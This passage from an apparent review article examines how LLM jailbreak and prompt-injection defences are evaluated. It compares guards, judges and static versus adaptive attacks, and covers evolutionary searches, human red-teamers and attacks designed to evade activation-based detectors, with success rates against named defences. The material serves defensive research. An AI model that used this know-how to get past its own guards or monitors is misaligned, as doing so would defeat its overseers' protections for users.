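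| JailGuard | Compares responses to altered prompts | 17.5% | 3.4% | −11.0 | −19.2 |
| SmoothLLM | Combines responses to randomly altered prompts | 30.5% | 9.1% | +1.4 | −13.9 |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects responses the model finds improbable | 34.9% | 0.7% | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| GradSafe | Screens prompts by their gradients | 36.8% | 9.5% | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety text to the prompt | 41.2% | 17.7% | −1.8 | −7.2 |

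PrimeGuard offered the best compromise because the output filter damaged ordinary answers so much. Multiple-choice tests alone can fail to detect such damage. For example, SmoothLLM slightly improved the models' scores on these tests but noticeably reduced how well the models followed written instructions.

An odd default setting partly explains how the two simple filters performed. Before checking its list of forbidden words, the output filter looks for a phrase typical of refusals and replaces the whole response if it finds none. The input filter applies the same test to the user's prompt, although an ordinary question would not normally contain such a phrase. These filters can therefore block almost anything, so their results are weak evidence about filters that classify content. The perplexity filter also differs from the method cited for it, since it scores the model's responses, while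 the cited method looks for improbable text in prompts.

RPO backfired most clearly. Even with no attack, it changed the answer from safe to harmful for 19.5% of requests. Smaller backfire rates are harder to interpret. GradSafe is a screen, so it should only be able to block answers, yet its backfire rate was 9.5%. Some of that presumably comes from differences between runs, since an attack that searches for a prompt may find a different one the second time.

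### How much depends on the judge

RPO appeared harmful under only one of the three judges. Attack success rose by 3.2 points when measured by the main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which was given only the response. A HarmBench classifier, which is given both the response and a description of the harmful behaviour, showed no clear effect. A check for refusal phrases showed an improvement of 2.0 points.

The text given to a judge can affect the results more than the choice of judge. Hong and colleagues had the HarmBench classifier score the saved responses from one attack twice, with different descriptions of the behaviour. Given the attacker's rewritten prompt, the classifier marked 83% to 94% of the responses as harmful, depending on the helper LLM. Given the original request, it marked 3% to 18%. Both versions cause errors, because the rewritten prompt can look suspicious enough to make a harmless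 response seem harmful, while the original request may no longer match what the model answered. The main judge's figures were in between, at 27% to 61%, but Hong and colleagues had no human labels to show which figures were most accurate.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar spread across eight attacks on three open-weight models. Attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data had an average success rate of 96.0% when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success. The rate fell to 62.7% when a trained classifier judged the responses, and to 2.7% when the judge was an LLM that also rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read 50 of one model's final responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

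No judge was consistently stricter than the others. For an attack based on fictional scenarios, the trained classifier gave a success rate of 0%, while the LLM judge gave 37.3%. The most effective attack also depended on the judge, so a defender who ranked threats by success rate could prepare for the wrong one.

Human labels make it possible to measure a judge's errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested automated judges on 596 human-labelled responses. A dedicated classifier found 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models had a similar or lower share of false alarms among their flags, but found between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. If 40% of the responses in a test were harmful and these error rates applied, the classifier would report an attack success rate of about 47%, while the chat models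 could report rates from about 3% to about 30%.

False alarms matter most when an attacker makes many attempts and a single flagged response counts as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, there is an 87% chance that it will flag at least one of 100 harmless responses to the same request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected success rates by multiplying them by the probability that a flagged response was harmful. In one case, an attack that relies on many samples had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

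Attacks given different numbers of attempts are not comparable, even with a better judge. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat the fictional-scenario attack by 32 points. The rewriting attack could generate up to 25 responses per request, and the fictional-scenario attack only one. When each could generate at most five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. That change also cut the number of separate searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

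### Combining defences

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested which combinations of defences work. It started with 19 attacks and 15 defences, all suited to an attacker who sees only the model's text and sends each attack as a single message. Attacks of the same type had the same query budget, and an attack counted as successful on a request if any attempt within the budget succeeded. The budget matters even without a jailbreak. When Vicuna, an old open-weight model, was given plain harmful requests, 33% of single tries produced a harmful answer, but 98% of requests produced at least one within 80 tries.

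Luo and Han used five of the most effective attacks to test three kinds of defence: guards that screen the prompt, changes to the prompt, and guards that screen the response. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, changes to the prompt helped least, cutting attack success by an average of 2% to 31%. RPO cut it by 2.2%, so both comparisons found it weak. The best single guard, WildGuard applied to the input, cut attack success by 79.9%.

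Combinations did better because the guards missed different attacks. On Vicuna, a pair of input guards let through 48% of requests when the attacker used another LLM to rewrite them, but 19% when the attacker used a set of templates to disguise them. For a group of three output guards, the figures were 4% and 53%. With both groups and a safety reminder in the prompt, each attack succeeded on 5% of requests.

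The table shows the three combinations that Luo and Han recommend. Attack success figures are average percentage reductions. Usefulness is the change in how often an LLM judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's. Luo and Han measured usefulness on three other models.

| Priority | Guards and changes | Attack success, older models | Usefulness | Attack success, GPT-5.4-mini | Attack success, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
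|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two input guards, a reminder, three output guards | −97.4% | −9.2% | −100.0% | −96.3% |
| Usefulness | Two input guards, two output guards | −94.6% | −7.8% | −92.3% | −96.1% |
| Low memory | Two input guards, one of them very small | −86.7% | −9.6% | −90.4% | −84.8% |

The averages give every attack equal weight, even one that rarely worked without a defence. On GPT-5.4-mini, the usefulness and low-memory combinations have almost equal averages, at 92.3% and 90.4%. But no attack succeeded on more than 1% of requests against the usefulness combination, while a rewriting attack still succeeded on 21.5% against the low-memory one. The usefulness combination's average was lowered mainly by an attack whose success rate it cut from 2% to 0.5%, which counts as a reduction of only 75%. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the low-memory combination let the same rewriting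 attack succeed on 57% of requests.

The security combination added about two seconds to each response in a test on an H100 chip. On the two newer models, it also rejected around 8% of a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The low-memory combination rejected 1.2%, and the undefended models rejected none.

In the detailed tables, two input guards alone stopped one of the attacks completely on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but the attack succeeded on 3% of requests after Luo and Han added two output guards. Adding guards that can only block responses should never let more attacks through, so the set-up probably differed between the runs. Differences of a few points between combinations of guards therefore deserve little weight.

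Luo and Han used the HarmBench classifier as their judge after comparing four judges with their own labels. It matched their labels on 82% of responses from undefended models and 90% from defended ones. They tested mostly on older models because, in pilot runs, the attacks almost never worked on the most advanced proprietary ones. They chose the five attacks for their success against models with no added defence, and acknowledge that this may have left out attacks aimed at particular guards.

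## Attacks designed against a known defence

Luo and Han tested their combinations of guards in a static evaluation, which uses a fixed set of attacks that were not designed with the defence in mind. Their results therefore don't show how the combinations would fare against someone who had studied them. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the attack against the particular defence being tested. Attacks on the same defence can succeed close to 0% of the time in a static evaluation and more than 90% of the time when they are adaptive.

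### Why the order of moves matters

Once a developer has built a defence, attackers can study it, test attacks against it and change their methods. A static evaluation reverses this order, because the attacks are already public and the developer can adjust the defence until those attacks fail.

Write S(d, a) for the success rate of attack a against defence d. The security of d depends on the best attack available:

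max over a of S(d, a)

Any fixed attack gives only a lower bound on the best attack's success rate. If it succeeds 2% of the time, the best attack succeeds at least 2% of the time, and possibly far more often. The invented rates below show how this can mislead someone choosing between two defences.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average of 1 and 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 2% | 5% | 90% | 3.5% | 90% |
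| Defence B | 30% | 35% | 40% | 32.5% | 40% |

A researcher who has only the first two attacks will prefer defence A. An attacker who can choose will use the third attack, against which B is much better. Adding the third attack to the test doesn't help if the researcher reports an average, because A's average over all three attacks is 32.3% and B's is 35%.

The worst case in the table assumes that the attacker uses the same attack on every request. An attacker who can try all three on each request may do better. Against A, the combined success rate would be between 90% and 97%. Against B, it could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on whether the attacks succeed on the same requests. A worst-case figure should therefore be reported with the number of attempts allowed per request.

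### Where the demand for adaptive tests came from

Researchers learned this from defences for image classifiers, most of which failed soon after publication. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argued in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned them against older defences. A new defence may stop such an attack for reasons that have little to do with robustness. For example, some defences distort the gradients that an attack follows, so the attack fails although the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knows this can find them another way. A similar effect in text probably explains the jump in SAFER's accuracy when Li and colleagues switched it to voting.

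Carlini and colleagues also adopted Kerckhoffs' principle, the nineteenth-century cryptographic rule of assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as new random numbers for each input, but it should be easy to replace, and attackers should not be able to work it out by querying the system.

An attacker should also test what the defence claims. If a defence claims only to resist changes up to a certain size, a larger change that fools the model does not refute that claim, though it may show that the defence is of little practical use.

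An adaptive test can still be a poor one. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose evaluations had already included adaptive attacks, as Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *AutoDojo*. Carlini and colleagues used "adaptive" to mean that a person should ask what could defeat a particular defence and then build that attack. Many recent papers on LLMs use the word in a weaker sense, for a general-purpose search that receives feedback from the defended system but is not redesigned for that defence.

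### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published LLM defences against adaptive attacks. Three change the prompt, three train the model on attacks, four are detectors, and two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

The study used four kinds of attacker: a gradient-based search, an LLM trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which an LLM revises earlier attempts, and people. More than 500 people took part, in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed and checked the successes by hand in case the search had only exploited a flaw in the scoring.

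The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Among the jailbreak defences, the success rate was 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate against their prompt-injection defence for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% against it with a fixed attack and 96% with the evolutionary search.

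They generally tested each defence on the benchmarks from its original paper, so these rates can't be used to rank the defences. However, they ran the evolutionary search against several defences on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios. For two models, the table compares the search's success rate with that of a fixed attack. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defence.

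| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | GPT-5 Mini: search | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
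| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | Compares tool calls with those of a second run | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even with no defence, so a developer who tested only with that attack could have concluded that any defence was perfectly secure. PIGuard was the most effective defence against the search on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

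Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness. Their results for Gemini support this, but Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a large difference over 80 scenarios. They expect a bigger search budget to raise the rates on GPT-5 Mini, but did not test this.

Tests on MELON directly measure how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with its paper and code, so most of the search's success did not depend on knowing the design.

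People were the strongest attackers. In 29 scenarios that both faced, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every one. However, the search was run only once, with a limit of 800 queries, while up to several hundred people worked independently. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants weren't told which model they faced or whether it had a defence, so attackers who knew both might have done better.

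### Smaller gaps in later studies

He and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 on smaller models and found a smaller gap. They tested seven prompt injection defences and recorded the highest success rate against each one among fixed attacks and among adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

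The two figures for Qwen3-4B come from different sets of cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases. They ran the adaptive attacks, which need far more computation, on 40 cases chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. This choice should inflate the adaptive figure. Yet when they averaged the rates across attacks instead of taking the highest, the undefended model's rate was 33.3% under fixed attacks and 32.1% under adaptive ones, so the adaptive attacks do not seem to have been especially strong in general.

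The attacks got past some of the defences. PIGuard's average attack success rate rose from 3.3% to 33.8%, which is no better than having no defence. Meta SecAlign's rose from 3.5% to 12.5%, so it still prevented more than half of the attacks that worked on the undefended model. In the larger study by Nasr and colleagues, Meta SecAlign prevented almost none. The increase was probably smaller here partly because the attackers were weaker, although the models also differed.

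He and colleagues also tested their own defence, RETA, which trains the model to check before each action whether the action follows from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time on average against RETA. The most effective reached 7.5%, or three successes in 40 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 20%. That same attack succeeded 50% of the time when the same model was trained only on fixed attacks. In some of the successful attacks on RETA, the model correctly described the injected instruction as untrusted and then carried it out anyway. These are good results, but they come from RETA's own developers, and the attacks were general searches that were not designed around its weaknesses.

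### An attacker with a small budget

AutoDojo, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, tests what a less powerful attacker can do. An LLM revises an injection over six rounds, and its only feedback is how many times each version succeeded. It isn't told which defence is running, or whether there is one. The table gives the results on AgentDojo tasks for GPT-4o-mini, an older model that is easy to attack.

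| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack | AutoDojo | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
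| Progent | Limits on actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | Limits on actions | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Limits on actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

In several rows, AutoDojo did worse than the fixed attack. Ma and colleagues start each search from existing attacks but require the final injection to be new, so AutoDojo can't return the fixed attack when that works best. Its injections are also subtler than the fixed attack's blunt commands, which work better against weak defences. A real attacker could use whichever worked, so the higher of the two figures is the better estimate of the risk.

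Attack success against PIGuard depends heavily on the attacker and the model. AutoDojo's success rate was 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini but only 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr and colleagues, with a larger budget and access to the detector's scores, reached 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Extra information did not always help the attacker. When Ma and colleagues added the reason for each failure and PIGuard's internal scores to the search's feedback, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The search then produced injections that got past the filter but were less likely to make the agent follow them. An attacker usually has to do both, and improving at one can reduce success at the other.

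Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request was less specific. With PIGuard running on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user spelled out the whole task, such as changing an address to a given one. The rate was 31.1% where the agent had to look up a detail, such as the amount of a bill, and 54.2% where the user left the choice of action to outside text, such as a to-do list. The last figure comes from only four user tasks, but the pattern appeared with other filters too. A benchmark made up mostly of precise requests could therefore make a filter look safer than it would be in everyday use.

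### Adaptive tests of isolation designs

Defences that limit what an agent can do, such as CaMeL and Progent, have the strongest results in AutoDojo. Nasr and colleagues had left out CaMeL and similar designs because these fix the agent's plan in advance, so an injection could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios, however the attacker worded it. The study by He and colleagues left them out for a similar reason.

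Narisetty and colleagues argue that confidence in these designs is premature. The older defences also looked strong on fixed benchmarks until someone attacked them adaptively, and the newer ones have had no standard test by independent attackers who know the design. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, ran a small test of Progent in which they attacked the LLM that writes and updates Progent's security policy.

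A standard attack had an average success rate of 25.8% with no defence and 4.2% against Progent, while the adaptive attack averaged 2.6% against Progent. These results are weak evidence that Progent is robust, because the test used one small model and one handmade attack, and Narisetty and colleagues did not report how well that attack worked without Progent. They suspect that wording meant to reassure the policy-writing LLM also made the agent less likely to obey the attack, the same trade-off that Ma and colleagues saw with PIGuard.

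AutoDojo adds a broader independent test. On AgentDojo tasks across five models, its attacks succeeded between 0% and 1.8% of the time against CaMeL and between 0.5% and 7.7% against Progent. A low rate is to be expected for CaMeL, because rewording an injection does not change the label that records where the text came from. But GPT-4o-mini completed only 26.3% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 66.7% without it. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, attacks on GPT-4o-mini with Progent succeeded 15.2% of the time with the fixed attack and 12.7% with AutoDojo, and the agent completed under 7% of ordinary tasks. An agent that can't finish its user's tasks may also fail at the attacker's, so some of the apparent security may come from the agent being less capable.

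Isolation designs have had some independent adaptive tests, but AutoDojo's attacker had a small budget and no information about the defence. A harder test would give the attacker the security policy and check whether it can do damage using only permitted actions, or leak information through the order of the agent's steps. It would also need tasks that require the agent to act on untrusted text, since a plan fixed in advance makes other tasks too easy to defend. Ma and colleagues developed ROPE, and their paper shares authors with PIGuard and DRIFT, so their results for those three are not fully independent.

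### Breaking and rebuilding a detector

Some papers attack a defence and then propose a replacement. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) did this with JBShield, a jailbreak detector that checks a model's internal activations for two warning signs. JBShield's developers had tested it against an attack modified to evade it and reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B.

Derya and Sunar assumed an attacker with full access to the model and JBShield's detector. An attack aimed only at the model's refusals succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, because the detector caught nearly all the prompts. A researcher who ran only this test would have concluded that the defence worked. An attack aimed at both the refusals and the detector succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, with a maximum of 53.4%. The maximum covers only the 88 of 100 prompts for which the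 search produced a candidate, so the attack succeeded on 47 of the original 100. JBShield can also adjust the model's activations when it finds a warning sign, and with this feature on, the highest success rate was 30.7%.

The replacement detector compares a prompt's internal pattern across several layers of the model with the patterns of ordinary and plainly harmful prompts, and flags any that fit neither. To get past it, an attacker must weaken the model's refusal without disturbing the pattern, and these aims conflict. When prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield were randomly paired with legitimate prompts, the new detector scored the attack prompt as more suspicious in about 99% of pairs. Derya and Sunar then designed another attack with full knowledge of the new detector. It succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

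The new attack makes this a much better test than a static one, but the developers were testing their own defence, as JBShield's developers had. Other researchers had already evaded detectors that applied the same kind of outlier test to raw activations. The 7% is best treated as a result that later attacks may improve on.

### Realistic attackers, partial protection and failed attacks

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited time and full knowledge because they want to know whether the defences work at all, not how much effort it takes to break them. Real attackers are more limited, since they have budgets and an operator can block an account that sends hundreds of suspicious requests. But a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary chips offers nothing like the security of encryption, which would take more computation to break than anyone has.

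Their attacks also needed fewer queries than one would expect from this argument. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. An attacker can often practise on a private copy of an open-source agent and detector, where no operator is watching.

The effort an attack takes still matters for hosted systems, and a single success rate doesn't show it. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, under adaptive prompt injection in coding tasks. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. Such a model gives operators real protection if they can limit attackers to a few attempts, but much less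 otherwise.

A defence that a determined attacker can break may still stop casual misuse. Nasr and colleagues accept this for detectors, which they call useful but limited. In their tests, PIGuard cut the success rate of the fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero, and many real attackers probably do copy known attacks. A static evaluation is the right test if the developer claims only that the defence blocks known attacks. However, this protection can stop working without any change to the defence, because once someone finds a strong attack, others can copy it. Ma and colleagues released a library of ready-made injections with their benchmark so that developers can test against them, but attackers could use the same library.

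Adaptive testing can never show that a defence works, since a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was not good enough. Nasr and colleagues say that an evaluation can at best fail to prove a defence broken. But if a capable attacker searches hard and finds nothing, that is much better evidence for the defence than passing a million random tests. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker searching for one might find it quickly.

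The failure of an attack designed against a known defence is stronger evidence for that defence when more effort went into the attack. The attack should succeed when the defence is absent, because otherwise its failure may have nothing to do with the defence. Further effort should also no longer raise the success rate. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's success rate was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve, so the main result of 28.0% was not the limit.

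## How the division shapes what is published

Attack papers outnumber defence papers in most counts, but the margin depends heavily on which papers are included. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports the largest count, which covers AI security in general, not only language models. Zhang concludes from it that the field rewards finding weaknesses more than fixing them.

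### Zhang's count

Zhang started from 16 systematization-of-knowledge papers (SoKs), which are long reviews of mature topics in security research. Zhang classified each work they cited by whether its main contribution was an attack or a defence, using the title, the SoK's description and, if necessary, the abstract. After Zhang removed duplicates and excluded surveys, benchmarks and papers with no dominant side, 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers remained, or 1.24 attack papers per defence paper.

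The SoKs differ greatly in their balance of attack and defence papers. One on black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one on certified robustness cites 19 and 162. In Zhang's table, 12 of the 16 SoKs cite more attacks than defences, although the text gives the number as 11. Adding up the table without removing duplicates gives a ratio of 1.40 attack papers to each defence paper. The ratio would be 1.10 without the SoK on black-box attacks and 1.92 without the one on certified robustness. The sample contains more attacks than defences, but it doesn't reliably show how many more there are in the field.

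Some labels are also debatable. One SoK covers tools that stop facial recognition systems from identifying people. Zhang counts these tools as attacks because they defeat the system, but people use them to defend their privacy. Swapping the labels in that SoK alone would lower the ratio from 1.40 to 1.26.

Zhang also compares the numbers of attack and defence papers in a group of ordinary surveys and reports an average ratio of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper. Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. For example, a survey with five attacks per defence and another with five defences per attack have an average ratio of 2.6, even if the two together contain equal numbers of attacks and defences. The average also leaves out a survey with 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers. Pooling all 16 surveys for which Zhang gives both numbers produces 641 attacks and 442 defences, a ratio of 1.45.

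Even surveys of the same topic can differ in their balance of attack and defence papers. In the sample, one 2026 survey of jailbreaking includes 25 attack papers and 31 defence papers, while another includes 41 and 8. Earlier surveys of text models may have added to the tilt towards attacks, since Goyal and colleagues found that these surveys reviewed attacks at length and defences only briefly.

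The balance between attacks and defences also varies by venue. The works cited in the SoKs include 189 attacks and 90 defences from security conferences and journals, and 332 attacks and 297 defences from AI venues. Defences outnumber attacks at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, four leading AI conferences, but there are 4.64 attacks per defence at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

### Older counts, and counts for language

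Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, counted papers directly instead of through citations. They found more than 400 from the previous three years at six top conferences. About 74% of the papers at machine-learning conferences and 40% of those at vision conferences were about defence. Zhang's ratios imply lower shares of 51% to 55% for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and 18% for CVPR. The two counts cover different years and use different labels, but counting through citations may well have made defences look rarer than they are.

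*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reviewed more than 80 papers on attacks that tamper with training data. About 54% of these papers dealt only with attacks, 35% only with defences and 11% with both.

Two counts deal specifically with language. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) collected 47 papers on adversarial text, of which 43 were about attacks, three dealt with testing and verification, and one specialised in defence. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of research ethics, labelled 80 peer-reviewed papers on NLP security from 2019 to 2024 by the contribution that the title and abstract emphasised. Its search terms left out "attack" and "defense" to avoid influencing the result. The labels add up to 44 attack papers, 30 defence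 papers and 6 that are both.

In the table, papers that are both count in both columns. Zhang gave every paper a single label.

| Count | Papers covered | Number | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2019) | Adversarial text | 47 | 91% | 2% |
| Akhtar and colleagues | Vision conferences | Over 400 with the row below | Not given | 40% |
| Akhtar and colleagues | Machine-learning conferences | | Not given | 74% |
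| Ramirez and colleagues | Poisoned training data | Over 80 | 65% | 46% |
| Lent and colleagues | NLP security | 80 | 63% | 45% |
| Zhang | AI security, through SoKs | 1,162 | 55% | 45% |

Defence research on language models has grown since 2019, when it barely existed. Lent and colleagues picked the later NLP sample from search results sorted by relevance, so it isn't random, but they estimate that it covers at least 35% of the NLP security papers at the field's main conferences. The balance in the sample varies by topic, with 22 attacks and 9 defences among papers on adversarial examples, and 15 attacks and 16 defences among papers on backdoors, in which tampered training data makes a model respond to a hidden trigger.

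### The incentive argument

Zhang's explanation for the imbalance is that attack papers are easier to write and publish. The core of the argument has three premises:

- One success is enough for an attack paper, while a defence paper has to claim that attacks fail in general.
- A later attack can destroy the value of a defence.
- Reviewers hold defence papers to a stricter standard.

If all three are true, a researcher who needs publications has a reason to work on attacks.

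Logically, an attack does have the easier task, but attack papers usually claim more than one success. They report a success rate over many inputs and compare it with earlier attacks, and these claims can be wrong too. Several SoKs that Zhang cites criticise weak evidence. Meeus and colleagues found flawed evaluations in many papers on whether an attacker can tell which texts an LLM was trained on. Carletti and colleagues found that attacks that reconstruct training data from gradients often work best when each gradient comes from a single example. Morris and colleagues found a similar problem when they retested word-substitution attacks, as most of TextFooler's success depended on loose limits on changes in meaning. Reviewers evidently held some attack papers to lenient standards, as we would expect from the argument.

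Later attacks do break many defences, but the twelve that Nasr and colleagues tested had already been published without having to survive a strong adaptive attack. The prospect of a public failure may still deter researchers from working on defences, but Zhang offers no interviews or career data to show whether it does. The many papers on certified robustness fit Zhang's argument, since no later attack can overturn a correct proof, but an SoK on that subject would cite mostly defences anyway.

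A defence is also harder to test if its code is missing. In Lent and colleagues' sample, 32 of the 44 attack papers had working links to code, compared with 15 of the 30 defence papers. Some defences may therefore go unbroken because few people can run them, though the sample is small.

The claim about reviewers has the least support. Zhang infers it from the kinds of claims the two sides make and from the ratio of attacks to defences at different venues. Neither shows what happened to rejected papers. Researchers may send attacks to security conferences and new training methods to machine-learning ones, which would produce the same ratios even if every reviewer were impartial. The surplus of defences at several large AI conferences also counts against a general preference for attacks. A better test would compare acceptance rates for attack and defence submissions of similar quality. Some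 conferences publish the reviews of rejected papers, so this test could use public data.

Zhang also suggests two causes that have little to do with reviewers. The first is that defences can cost far more to build than attacks. For example, an academic laboratory can extract a neural network by measuring the physical signals of the chip it runs on, but preventing this may require new hardware. The second is that companies keep many of their defences secret. One SoK on stealing models from phones and other devices reported knowing of no industry defences against several kinds of attack, but some may exist. The literature could therefore contain few defences even if companies use many. OpenAI's description of GPT-Red is a partial exception because it explains how the company trains models against attacks, although outsiders can't repeat the training.

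Zhang calls for stronger public research on defence, more realistic evaluation, clearer routes from research to working products and more institutional support for people who fix weaknesses. Zhang does not want fewer attack papers, or equal numbers of attack and defence papers. The paper does not specify how conferences or funders should change their incentives, so it is hard to judge whether the changes would work. Extra rewards for defence papers, for example, could lead researchers to publish more defences tested only on old attacks.

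### The case for attack research

Researchers need to know how a system fails before they can defend it well. Zhang accepts this and considers the view that a surplus of attacks is right for a young field. Attack research can also correct exaggerated fears. In another of the SoKs, Du and colleagues found that some attacks on shared gradients are weaker than earlier papers had suggested.

Zhang replies that in older areas, such as adversarial examples, researchers have already spent years mapping the threats, so another attack may be worth less than a better defence. Zhang also points out that the gap between attack and defence papers widened as the field grew, when one would expect it to narrow. This second point is weak because it relies on the difference between the two counts rather than their ratio. If there were always 1.24 attack papers per defence paper, the gap would widen from 6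 papers to 24 as the number of defence papers grew from 25 a year to 100.

The NLP adversarial-example papers labelled by Lent and colleagues include 9 attacks and 4 defences from 2019–2021, and 13 attacks and 5 defences from 2022–2024. These numbers are too small to show a trend, but they give no sign that the field moved from attacks to defences as it matured. However, the systems under attack changed during those years, and a new kind of model or agent needs new attack research even if people understood the old ones well.

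Defenders also need attacks. Chen and colleagues, for example, needed a strong search for injections to train their defence. Nasr and colleagues used attacks to show that published defences did not work, which helps anyone who would have relied on them. Counting such a paper only as an attack leaves out its contribution to defence.

Another objection is that the field has enough ideas for defences but too few people turning them into usable products. A defence may be too slow, make ordinary answers worse or require changes to a company's systems, and another paper would not fix these problems. Zhang agrees that turning ideas into products may be the main obstacle in some areas, but argues that private engineering does not build up shared knowledge. This is a good reason to publish more about deployed defences, but a weaker one for publishing more new defences.

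### Problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate

More defence papers will help only if researchers can tell which defences work. Rando and colleagues think this has become harder with LLMs, and they warn that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress. They base this on case studies of jailbreaks, prompt injections, poisoned training data, models meant to resist harmful retraining, and two problems about what a model has learned from its training data.

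The problems are difficult partly because they lack clear definitions. Misclassifying an image is clearly an error, but people disagree about which answers are harmful. It is also unclear which inputs should count as attacks. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness.

Questions about training data have also become harder to define. Researchers could once ask whether a particular record was in a small dataset. But an LLM might be able to summarise the plot of *Harry Potter* because it was trained on reviews and encyclopaedia articles, so this doesn't prove that it was trained on the book. The goal of removing knowledge from a model has become vaguer too. It was once to erase the effect of a single record, but now it may be to remove everything about bioweapons while keeping the rest of biology.

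The problems are harder to solve because there is no formula for harm that an attacker can maximise or a defender can minimise. Rando and colleagues say that people often find stronger attacks than automated searches do, so defenders lack a good supply of attacks to train on. In newer work, people still beat the automated search in a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, but Chen and colleagues and OpenAI have each trained models on strong attacks generated by other models.

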